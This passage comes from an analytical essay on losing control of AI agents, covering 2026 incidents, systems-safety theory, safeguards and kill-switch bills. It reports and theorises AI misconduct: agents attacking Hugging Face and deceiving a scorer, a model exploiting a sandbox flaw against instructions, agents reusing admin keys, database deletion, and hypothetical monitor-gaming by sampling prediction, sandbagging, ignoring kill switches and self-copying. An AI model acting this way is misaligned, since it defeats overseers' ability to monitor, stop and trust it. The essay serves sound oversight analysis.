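| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 9 days from the start | Same day to Hugging Face, 1 day to the public |
| OpenAI's agent at the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Australian government on 10 September | 44–74 days | 10–40 days |
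| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | By 30 July | The public on 30 July | 91–120 days for both delays together | Included in the previous column |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | By September | Public confirmation in September | 93–152 days for both delays together | Included in the previous column |

The ranges allow for any day in the months named. For Anthropic and Google, they end at the public disclosure, though either company may have told the affected organisations earlier.

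In the Hugging Face incident, almost all the delay came before OpenAI found evidence of its role. OpenAI disclosed that role the next day, when Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it (OpenAI, 2026). A company in that position gains little by waiting, because the victim may soon identify it anyway.

Nobody had announced the Medicare incident, and OpenAI told the government 10 to 40 days after discovering it, depending on which day in August it found out. Whichever day it was, OpenAI took longer to discover the incident than to report it. If a rule had required companies to notify victims within three days of discovery, the government would have found out 7 to 37 days sooner, but still at least 47 days after the event. To shorten the delay much further, OpenAI would have had to notice the agent's activity earlier.

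The companies eventually stopped the systems in all four incidents, so these are cases of delayed correction rather than permanent loss of control. Three of the four happened during tests, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on the models that attacked Hugging Face. Such incidents provide little evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same.

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This is a personal opinion that a single incident cannot establish. But OpenAI could reconstruct the attack partly because the agents wrote out their plans openly and aimed their deception at a scoring program. The investigation would have been much harder if the agents had been trying to deceive the investigators instead.

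## How model, incentives and infrastructure affect one another

OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by changing either its models or the software around them. This fits the view of many engineers who study accidents, who treat control as a property of a whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures. On this view, the system account and the operator account are both incomplete, because a model's tendencies, its operator's incentives and the available controls all affect one another.

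### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson sets out this view in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) and calls her theory of accidents STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Traditional safety analysis divides a machine into parts, estimates how often each part will fail and combines the results. Leveson and Thomas object in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that some accidents happen even though every part works as specified. In one of their examples, a car rental company in Washington state installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When ferries carried the cars, the devices worked perfectly and disabled them, so the cars were stuck on board until tow trucks arrived.

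STAMP analyses safety in terms of control loops. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about the results. It chooses its next action using a "process model", its picture of what the process is doing and how it will respond. According to a presentation published by INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, accidents involving software and people often occur when this picture is wrong. Leveson and Thomas give the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its legs normally produced false signals as they unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention this, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

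The matching method of analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draw the control loops, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what might cause each one. A controller can omit a necessary action, take a harmful one, act at the wrong time, or continue for too long or too short a time. With the invoice agent, the company might never give the stop command, give it halfway through an update that ought to finish, give it after the money has left the account, or lift it before anyone has repaired the fault.

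### One control loop with two kinds of fault

Steve Barrett and colleagues applied the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). In their main example, which is hypothetical, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read the chats of suspected terrorists and flag any plan for a bombing. Intelligence officers act on the flags. Other staff, the controllers, check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the agent's flags with threat reports from other sources. The controllers can change the terms the agent looks for, rewrite its prompt, update the model or take the agent out of service.

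| Part of the loop | Fault on the operator's side | Fault on the model's side |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Staff miscalculate the error rate from their samples | The agent predicts which chats staff will sample and behaves well only on those |
| Picture of the process | Staff do not realise that suspects have adopted new code words | Training gave the agent a strong preference for privacy that staff do not know about |
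| Decision | Staff depend on the agent and leave it unchanged despite its errors | None in this example |
| Carrying out the decision | Approval procedures delay an update | The agent ignores an instruction that conflicts with its own priorities |

The feedback loop shows how the two kinds of fault can combine. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent leaves 10,000 chats unflagged and that 40 of them contain threats. If staff check 500 at random, they have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one threat. If the agent knows which 500 they will check and handles those correctly, they will find none, and checking 1,000 would not help if the agent knew those too. The failure depends on both faults, because an honest agent would do no harm with information about how staff choose their samples, and staff would probably catch a deceptive agent that lacked it.

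The method can also understate the model's contribution. In one table, Barrett and colleagues consider an agent that obeys a kill switch only when doing so does not interfere with its own goals. They classify the cause as the controller's mistaken assumption that the agent had the intended goals. But correcting that assumption would not make the agent obey. Elsewhere they do list the same behaviour as a fault in the agent itself.

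### Six conditions for stopping a system

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI failures might spread, makes a broader version of the argument. It distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process that component takes part in. The paper argues that people's ability to intervene depends on whether they can locate the process, observe what it does and isolate the relevant parts, and whether they have real authority to act. The other two factors it lists are how heavily important functions depend on the system and whether there is an independent fallback.

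A fallback makes it easier to switch a system off, but if the fallback is another copy of the same system, operators may have to stop that copy too. Sienicki and Sienicki write the ability to intervene as a function of all six conditions but do not specify the function, so nobody can use it to calculate how much a better fallback would make up for poor monitoring. Their analysis draws on Leveson's work and adds no experiments, so it does not independently confirm her theory.

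The six conditions reflect a system's disposition to resist correction only through its effects, for instance if the system hides its activity and becomes harder to observe, or copies itself and becomes harder to locate. A company that assessed the conditions while its agent was behaving well might therefore miss the danger. The general claim that model, incentives and infrastructure interact is of little use without evidence about particular interactions, three of which seem especially relevant to correction.

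### Commercial pressure and persistence

Companies that sell agents have a reason to train them to persist, because customers value an agent less if it gives up at the first obstacle. That persistence can also make an agent harder to contain, as OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 when it described the long-running model it had suspended from internal use.

In one test, OpenAI asked this model to find a faster way to train a small language model and told it to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's own instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could submit the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen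 the method, and several later record-setting entries used it.

A more persistent agent can get past a barrier that used to be adequate, even if the operator changes nothing. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an agent that makes five attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through, and one that makes 300 has about a 95 per cent chance.

The link to commercial pressure is less certain. OpenAI does not mention such pressure, and scientific ambition could explain this model's training equally well, since the model also disproved a mathematical conjecture. Customers also have reasons to avoid agents that exceed their instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. Training a model to be persistent also need not make it less obedient. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them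 aligned for longer. Commercial pressure would do the most damage if it led a developer to train for persistence and skip the training that helps models remember instructions.

### Access and trust

An operator's decisions about access determine whether a harmful tendency can cause harm. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted an entire database despite instructions not to modify the code. It could not have done so with read-only access to the database. They also point out that an agent able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could give itself more computing resources or wider privileges. An equally skilled agent without that access could not do this.

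This interaction has the firmest support of the three because it follows largely from how software permissions work. OpenAI's preliminary tests after the Hugging Face attack also suggest that the software around the agents matters a great deal, although the tests changed the agents' instructions as well as that software.

The model also affects how operators behave, because they give more access to models that seem reliable. Barrett and colleagues warn that organisations may relax their precautions after a period without accidents, even if they were just lucky. A real improvement can have the same effect. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one job out of 100 and each mistake costs £1,000, so the average loss is £10 per job. A better model makes a serious mistake in one job out of 1,000, so the company trusts it with jobs where each mistake costs £20,000. The average loss rises to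 £20 per job, although the model is ten times more reliable. The company may still be better off if the larger jobs earn enough, but anyone who compared only the models would have expected losses to fall.

### Systems that people do not want to lose

A system might also weaken its operator's will to stop it. If advanced systems could persuade people to grant them wider access, as Stix and colleagues fear, they could presumably persuade people to leave them running. This is an inference about future systems, not an observation. The blackmail experiments do not support it, because threats work differently from persuasion.

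There is better evidence that people's attachment to a system can have this effect without the system persuading anyone, as the return of GPT-4o showed. Training a model not to manipulate people would not solve this problem, since people can become attached to a model that is simply pleasant and helpful.

Attachment is one of several ways a system's value can make its operator reluctant to act. Besides lost revenue and dependent users, Barrett and colleagues mention powerful investors, and they add that people who have staked their reputations on a project find it hard to admit that it has gone wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it but have no workable alternative. In all these cases, the better the system does its job, the harder it is to switch off, even if it would never resist.

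### Whether anyone is left to answer

A systems analysis can give a definite answer about who should act, although it is reasonable to worry that everyone involved can blame somebody else if failures come from a whole arrangement. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, even though identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots braked harder and for longer than they needed to. The university could have blamed the pilots, retrained them or bought stronger pedals, but the best remedy was to correct the software. The people who maintain the simulator are responsible for that correction, and it works whoever is flying.

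Investigators taking the same approach to the invoice agent would ask who should have given the stop command and what that person needed to know. They could name a finance manager who had authority but received no warning, an engineer who never tested the command, and a developer whose model accepted unverified notices, each with a specific problem to fix.

The objection is stronger where nobody controls the whole system. An agent may run on one company's platform, use another company's model and work for a third. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully addressed systems with several AI agents or without a single controller, and these are the cases in which responsibility is most likely to go unassigned. STPA also does not determine who should pay for the damage. A company could use a long list of contributing causes to make its part look small, and a court would still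 need a legal rule for dividing the cost.

Investigators may also be biased towards blaming the operator. According to Barrett and colleagues, Leveson considers it a mistake to concentrate on the event that triggered an accident, because the organisation's controls have usually weakened beforehand. This is good advice when the trigger is a chance event, such as a storm. But if the trigger is a model's tendency to deceive, investigators should not treat it as incidental, because it may reappear wherever anyone uses the model.

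### Whether a capable system would defeat any arrangement

Another objection to the systems view is that an AI system far more capable than the people in charge of it could find a way around any arrangement they made. Only its disposition to accept correction would then matter.

Chin and colleagues use "requisite variety" for the capacity a controller needs, including reach and reaction time. People would lack it if a system could create problems faster than they could respond. Barrett and colleagues add that a controller who cannot react in time has to act on predictions, which may be poor when the AI system is fast and complex.

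Less capable controllers sometimes succeed. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who directs thousands of people with far more combined ability. They accept that AI may differ in speed and in how widely it could deceive. Employees also have conflicting interests and often report one another, while copies of one model may share the same tendencies. Most of the agents on the message board, for example, joined the attack on Hugging Face. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their method would work for systems much more capable than people. They say that if the method showed that no arrangement could control a planned system, that would be a reason not to build it.

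Even if the objection is correct, incentives would still matter before deployment, when developers could change the model. A system's disposition comes from its training, and developers choose that training under commercial pressure. The objection also covers only part of the problem. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control because of AI behaviour far below the level of superintelligence, and the invoice agent is a small example.

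### The "state of vulnerability"

The *Playbook* describes a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough access and ability for one malfunction to set off a loss of control. According to Stix and colleagues, people can create this state by giving a capable system broad access, perhaps to keep up with a competitor, which is the kind of failure the operator account describes. A system can also create it by getting around its restrictions, as the system account would predict. The concept can be used to examine whether the balance between these two accounts shifts as systems become more capable.

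The trigger may be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a "pure malfunction", a fault that involves no unintended goal. In their example, a question about one very rare string of letters led GPT-2 and GPT-3 to produce an explanation of the word "distribute". That error was harmless, but an equally strange one in a system that runs a power grid might not be.

A highly capable system that fully accepted correction could still black out a region by mistake. Limits on its access would reduce the damage, and they would keep working because the system would not be trying to evade them. The operator's controls therefore remain important in accidents however capable the system is, which counts against the claim that a highly capable system's disposition would decide everything. Greater capability makes disposition matter more mainly when a system deliberately resists correction, because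 the system is then better able to defeat those controls.

Stix and colleagues also argue that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that the chance of a malfunction is zero. The lack of a guarantee is not enough to show this. If the chance of a disastrous malfunction were 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one would reach about 40 per cent after 50 years and 87 per cent after 200. But if the yearly chance started at 1 per cent and safety work halved it every year, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. The argument therefore works only if the risk does not fall quickly. Stix and colleagues give a reason to expect this, since every change to a system or its access creates new risks, but they do not estimate how large those risks are.

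### Harm through access that someone granted

One reply to the capability objection is that even a very intelligent system can do nothing without computing power, passwords, money or people who act on its answers, all of which somebody has to provide. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that great cognitive ability alone does not show that a system is dangerous, because its effects depend partly on its resources and authority. An operator could therefore stay in control of a very capable model by giving it very little access. This argument is convincing for many current products. The invoice agent, for example, could not have paid the stranger if it had only been able to draft payments for a clerk to send.

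The reply fails when a system obtains access that nobody meant to give it. OpenAI had told its long-running model to post only on Slack, but the model reached GitHub through a flaw in the sandbox. If "granting" access includes every mistake an operator makes, such as running a model in a flawed sandbox, the reply is true by definition and leaves open whether a careful operator could have prevented the harm. More capable systems are also likely to find uses for their access that the operator did not foresee. Stix and colleagues advise operators to consider every action that a form of access makes possible, which is hard when the system can think of more actions than the operators can.

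A system can also act through people. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it may influence someone who has the authority it lacks. Even a model that only answers questions can do this, and an operator could rule it out only by letting nobody read the answers.

Limits on access also have to be in place before the harm begins. Sienicki and Sienicki write that in a sufficiently fragile network, a single action could set off failures that continue after the AI system has stopped. The operator therefore has to judge in advance how much access is safe, and will usually rely on tests of what the system can do. Barrett and colleagues warn that a system may deliberately perform below its ability in such tests. The operator might then choose limits that are too weak for what the system can actually do.

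## Where each account puts the safeguards

An operator has to set an agent's limits before any harm begins, so somebody must choose safeguards without knowing what will cause the next failure. On the system account, the effort should go into training the model to accept correction, testing it before release and limiting what it can do. On the operator account, a company without logs or a working stop command needs better infrastructure, while a company that has both but will not use them needs an incentive to do so.

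| Safeguard | Where it assumes the fault lies | Step it mainly protects | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for corrigibility | System | Stopping | An operator who never gives the order |
| Testing before release | System | Noticing | Faults that appear only in real use |
| Limits on capability | System | Stopping | Ordinary mistakes by weaker systems |
| Narrow permissions | Infrastructure | Restoring, because there is less to restore | Harm the agent can do within its permissions |
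| Stop mechanism outside the system's reach | Infrastructure | Stopping | Reluctance to use it |
| Logs the agent cannot alter | Infrastructure | Tracing | Warnings that nobody acts on |
| Rehearsed shutdowns | Infrastructure | Deciding and stopping | Reluctance when real money is at stake |
| Liability | Incentives | Deciding | Harm that nobody can trace to the company |
| Outside authority to order a stop | Incentives | Deciding | Incidents the authority hears about too late |
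| Independent auditors | Incentives | Noticing | Faults the model also hides from auditors |
| Fallback plans | Incentives | Deciding | Systems that nothing else can replace |

Several of these safeguards help with the decision to stop, but only narrow permissions do much to help with restoring, and they do so by preventing damage beforehand. None of the safeguards recovers money that a stranger has already withdrawn.

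### Changing the model

Corrigibility training is the only safeguard in the table that would make a capable system less inclined to defeat the others. It may carry a safety tax, and it is hard for a developer to establish by testing whether the training worked. Suppose a model ignores a stop command once in 10,000 jobs. A developer who runs 1,000 test jobs has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing this, while customers who run a million jobs a day would see it about 100 times daily. The developer's chance is lower still if the model behaves better when it detects a test. Testing can still catch common faults, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

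Lawmakers seem to have left corrigibility training to developers, which is understandable when nobody can yet specify training that reliably produces it. They have proposed tests and limits instead. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's review of US proposals, describes both kinds. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead a process for testing models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed.

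One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. A regulator could not apply this criterion to a model by itself, because the result depends on which stop mechanism the human uses. Grok 4, for example, could get past a script in its own workspace but not a closed test environment. Even a limit on capability therefore needs a standard for infrastructure.

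### Changing what surrounds the model

Government security guidance already recommends narrow permissions, protected logs and emergency controls. A company may have all of these and still discover in an emergency that one of its agents has an open session. To prevent this, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. Agents get no system access until they pass the drill.

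An agent's reply to a stop order matters less than what the agent can still access. A model may report that it has stopped while its harness continues a job started earlier. An organisation that checks only the reply will miss this.

Agents that work together also have to be drilled together. If each of 100 agents stops 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all of them stop in only about 37 per cent of drills. Even that figure may be too high, because the agents may not be independent, since one can leave behind something that another uses. At OpenAI, agents regained administrator access with keys and code from earlier agents.

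The rule about access makes the first drill difficult, because the company cannot test whether it can cut an agent off from real systems that the agent cannot yet reach. The company therefore needs to run the first drill on a realistic copy of its systems, and should repeat the drill after the agent goes into service or gains new tools. Drills also test people. If the finance department and the engineers each expect the other to give the order, they will find this out without losing any money.

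A drill cannot reproduce the consequences of a real shutdown, though. A manager who gives the order promptly on a quiet Sunday may hesitate on the busiest day of the year. The model may also recognise drills and cooperate only during them. That matters less if the company cuts off access from outside, because the result then does not depend on the model's cooperation.

Drills do not help anyone notice a fault. To detect faults, Jim Sherlock, the security specialist who recommended time-limited credentials, suggests sending agents' requests through a gateway, according to IT Brew. The gateway checks for sudden increases in the number of requests, unusually large data transfers and repeated denials of permission. An agent that kept requesting access it had been refused would produce many denials. The invoice agent would probably produce none of these signs, because its four payments looked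 like any others.

### Changing what the operator stands to lose

Liability makes a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on strangers. Crowell & Moring's review lists two bills that would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking: Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act.

In the earlier example of a profitable agent that may be faulty, a company that bore a quarter of the harm stopped the agent when it thought a fault was 80 per cent likely, and one that bore all of the harm stopped it at 20 per cent. If a company is liable for all of the harm but victims can trace only half of it to the company, it will stop the agent at 40 per cent. Liability therefore works better when there are good logs. But it also gives companies a reason to keep poor logs, unless the law requires good ones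 or courts hold their absence against the operator. Liability also has little effect on a firm worth £1 million that causes £10 million of harm, because the firm cannot lose more than it has.

A fallback can have a larger effect than liability. In the same example, keeping an older version of the agent as a fallback cut the figure to 8 per cent, although the company still bore only a quarter of the harm. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, which sells security software, told ITPro that organisations should list the business processes that contain AI models, the providers they rely on, and the data and systems connected to them. He thinks small companies are more likely to depend on a single model. They would therefore gain the most from a second provider, although they can least afford one.

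Independent auditors are meant to catch problems that a company would prefer to overlook. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September that includes internal and external safety auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad audit can presumably back out. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. That difficulty is a good reason for more scrutiny, but it also limits what auditors can find.

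### The AI Kill Switch Act

None of the federal proposals discussed here had become law by early December 2026. Of these, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals most directly with shutdown, and it draws on all three diagnoses. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July.

Its infrastructure requirement is that covered companies maintain the technical ability to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. To be covered, a company must offer the system to others through a hosted service or similar channel and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing power used to develop the system must also cost more than $100 million at market prices.

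The bill addresses operators' incentives by giving an outside authority power to intervene. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security can determine that a "covered incident" has occurred and order the company to take proportionate action. The company then has to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Federal officials check compliance by audit or inspection.

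The definition of a covered incident reflects the system account. An incident counts, whether or not it harms anyone, if the system sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursues a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Other conduct counts only if it is unintended and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The bill therefore covers a company that is slow to stop a malfunction, but excludes harm to strangers from an agent that did exactly what its operator intended, even if the operator profits from it.

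The penalties may also be too small for the largest companies. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from one system would take in more than $20 million a day by leaving it on. But the Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene.

Timing is another weakness. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed less than three days. The order could end a long-running failure but would usually come too late to stop a fast one. The bill also does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown, and its audits come after an order. The department could add drills when it writes the detailed rules.

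The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover the Hugging Face attack, which inspired it but began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, but "other structured testing" has no such limit. Some exclusion makes sense, because researchers deliberately provoke sabotage in tests and should not have to report it every time they succeed. A narrower exclusion could cover only effects that stay inside the test environment. As drafted, the bill might exclude three of the four 2026 incidents described earlier.

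In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast, and will have a leadership post in the Democratic House that follows. Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

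### Other bills and laws

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act relies more heavily on companies' good faith. It would require developers of advanced AI to install a kill switch but let them decide whether to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill addresses infrastructure but not incentives, so it would not help if a company had a working switch and was reluctant to press it. Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Eight days later Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House.

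The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, is mainly about organisations that cannot see which agents are running on their networks. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, NIST would write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents, while for everyone else the standards would be guidance. The bill could help a company find an agent that an employee set up and forgot, which an off switch controlled by the developer would not do.

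The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes closest to the incentive diagnosis. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a new official at the Commerce Department who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. Licensing could make it harder for a company to pick a lenient assessor. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's review adds that this power covers development and internal use as well as deployment. It could therefore apply before any harm occurred, and to a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act handles both cases poorly.

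An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to promptly shut down models that cost more than $100 million to train, including during training. This duty covered only copies under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. His objection gives priority to extrinsic factors, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch among other options, according to The Indian Express.

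The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by their use, which better meets Newsom's objection. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit decisions, must design them to log events automatically and to let a person bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. The organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, however much money it moved. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2028 for AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws.

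### Who may press the button

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who may order or carry out a stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | The company; Homeland Security may order it to act |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | The company; the Commerce Secretary may order it to act |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Fast-track attempt failed in the Senate; separate House bill introduced | The company, under Kennedy's bill |
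| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced in the House | The organisation whose network the agent is on |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer; cluster operators for their customers' computing |
| California executive order | Panel to study the options | Undecided |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, but these duties start in 2027 and 2028 | The person whom the user organisation assigns; national authorities can also order a system's withdrawal |

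IT Brew discusses whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should be the one to shut down AI built into a company's software. Both need a way to do so, because each can stop something the other cannot. If they act separately, a vendor that withdraws a model without warning may interrupt a customer's agent halfway through a job, so the customer needs a way to bring the job to a safe point without the model.

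### False alarms and abuse

Someone may trigger a shutdown by mistake or for bad reasons. A government might use an emergency order to punish a company it dislikes, and a hacker might use the company's shutdown mechanism to take a service offline.

Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that under the Act, the AI company would carry out a shutdown order itself, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers. A hacker who broke into the department would still have to convince the company that a forged order was real. This does not protect the company's own shutdown mechanism, which needs the same security as its most valuable passwords.

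The protection against a mistaken order is weaker. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and could wait five more days for an answer, while the order stayed in force. If the Secretary did not answer, the request would fail, and the company would have to go to a federal appeals court. A wrongful shutdown could easily last more than a week. But the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June without any such law, so a statute that defines the grounds for an order, allows an appeal and requires a report to Congress might also restrain the government's power.

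### Disruption

Paul objected that the open-ended requirement in Kennedy's bill could extend to search engines and medical software, and he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. The AI Kill Switch Act's thresholds would exempt most companies that make software for doctors. But they would not help a clinic whose prescription tool relied on a large developer's model if the developer had to withdraw that model.

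The bill also includes responses short of a full shutdown. The department would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable a single capability, or move dependent services to a backup or earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. A company that had disabled only its model's ability to run code could have left the prescription tool working. If a company hasn't prepared these measures in advance, its only options in an emergency may be to do nothing or to turn everything off.

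Disruption is therefore a strong objection to an untested switch but a weaker one to requiring companies to prepare. Ordinary outages also take models offline, so a clinic with a fallback would benefit even if no government ever ordered a shutdown. One supporter goes further, saying in a press release from Ted Lieu's office that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from competitors. This may be partly right, since a hospital has good reason to prefer a system it can stop. But if the commercial advantage were large, companies would have little need for a law, and ISACA's poll suggests that few regularly test a shutdown process.

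### Copies and systems that resist

A mandated switch does not shut down copies that somebody else runs. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a system as a service, so a developer that only published its model's weights would fall outside the Act's definition unless the department changed that definition. Semafor adds that a model may take steps of its own, such as copying itself across the internet, hiding its motives or disabling the switch.

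A law can still require companies to control the copies they run themselves, as SB 1047 would have done. That covers a hosted model until someone steals it or it escapes. Some experts would build switches into the processors that run AI, according to The Indian Express, which warns that the redesign could take years. Such a switch might stop a copy no matter who was running it, so this design best answers the objection about copies. But it makes the objection about abuse worse, because the switch would be the most attractive target for hackers and governments.

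Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature. Giella reports that he wants policymakers to focus on mandatory monitoring because AI systems cannot yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down. The events at Hugging Face partly support him. The agents did take control of another company's machines, but OpenAI could end their runs once it decided to, and the worst delays were in noticing the problem and deciding to act. Even so, OpenAI took hours to begin stopping the runs after its final alert. Monitoring deserves priority if a government can require only one safeguard, but operators also need a quick way to act on an alarm.

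### The cost of the wrong diagnosis

The earlier worked example of a mostly compliant system (0.9) and a resistant one (0.2) lets us compare the two mistakes. Suppose a government can pay for a complete fix on only one side.

| What the government fixes | Chance of correction, mostly compliant system | Chance of correction, resistant system |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's decision and the stop mechanism | 0.90 | 0.20 |
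| The system | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Wrongly blaming the system lowers the rate of successful correction by 50 percentage points if the system is mostly compliant, while wrongly blaming the operator lowers it by 20 points if the system is resistant. By this measure alone, wrongly blaming the system is the worse mistake.

But the failures may not be equally harmful. A mostly compliant system that nobody stops might pay a few more forged invoices, while a resistant one might copy itself to machines that nobody can find. The two mistakes are equally bad if a failure with the resistant system does 2.5 times as much harm. If it does ten times as much, fixing the system is the better choice whenever the chance that the system is resistant exceeds 20 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why two people can agree that today's systems mostly comply and still disagree about what to fix, since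 one of them may expect a resistant system's failure to be far worse.

The mistakes also differ in how easily people can discover and reverse them. A company that buys a better model to fix a problem with its approval process will keep losing money and eventually notice. If a government relies on switches and logs and the systems turn out to resist, a system may have disabled the switch and altered the logs before anyone finds out. The safeguards may also have encouraged people to give that system more access.

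Limiting capability does harm if operators are the real problem. A pause on advanced development would give up whatever benefits the new systems would have brought, while existing agents carried on with the same missing logs. A pause is easier to reverse than an AI system's escape, but lifting it would not make up for the time people had gone without a useful medicine.

### Safeguards worth having on either account

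Narrow permissions are useful whichever account is right, because they limit the damage from an honest mistake as well as a deliberate attack. Logs that the agent cannot alter help investigators reconstruct a clerk's error and make it harder for a deceptive system to hide what it did. A stop mechanism outside the system's reach protects against a frozen program as well as a disobedient one. Companies can begin installing all of these now and test them with drills.

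Fallbacks also belong on this list, though their benefit on the system account is less obvious. They make a reluctant manager more willing to act, and they let an operator stop a system on weak evidence, which matters if the system may be hiding the strong evidence. The fallback should preferably run on a different developer's model or on no model, since a second copy of the same model may have the same fault.

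Testing before release is also useful on both accounts, provided developers test the whole system and not just the model. A test of the invoice agent could include a forged notice, a genuine stop command and a finance manager who has to decide whether to issue it. This would measure the model's caution, the company's controls and how quickly people act.

The case for the remaining safeguards depends more on which account is right. Liability and outside orders help most if operators are reluctant to stop, although liability can also give developers a reason to build safer models. Corrigibility training is worth a large safety tax only if systems are likely to resist, but research on it has to start well before anyone knows whether they will. A broad limit on capability is the hardest to justify as a precaution for both cases, because almost all of its benefit depends on the system account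 being right.
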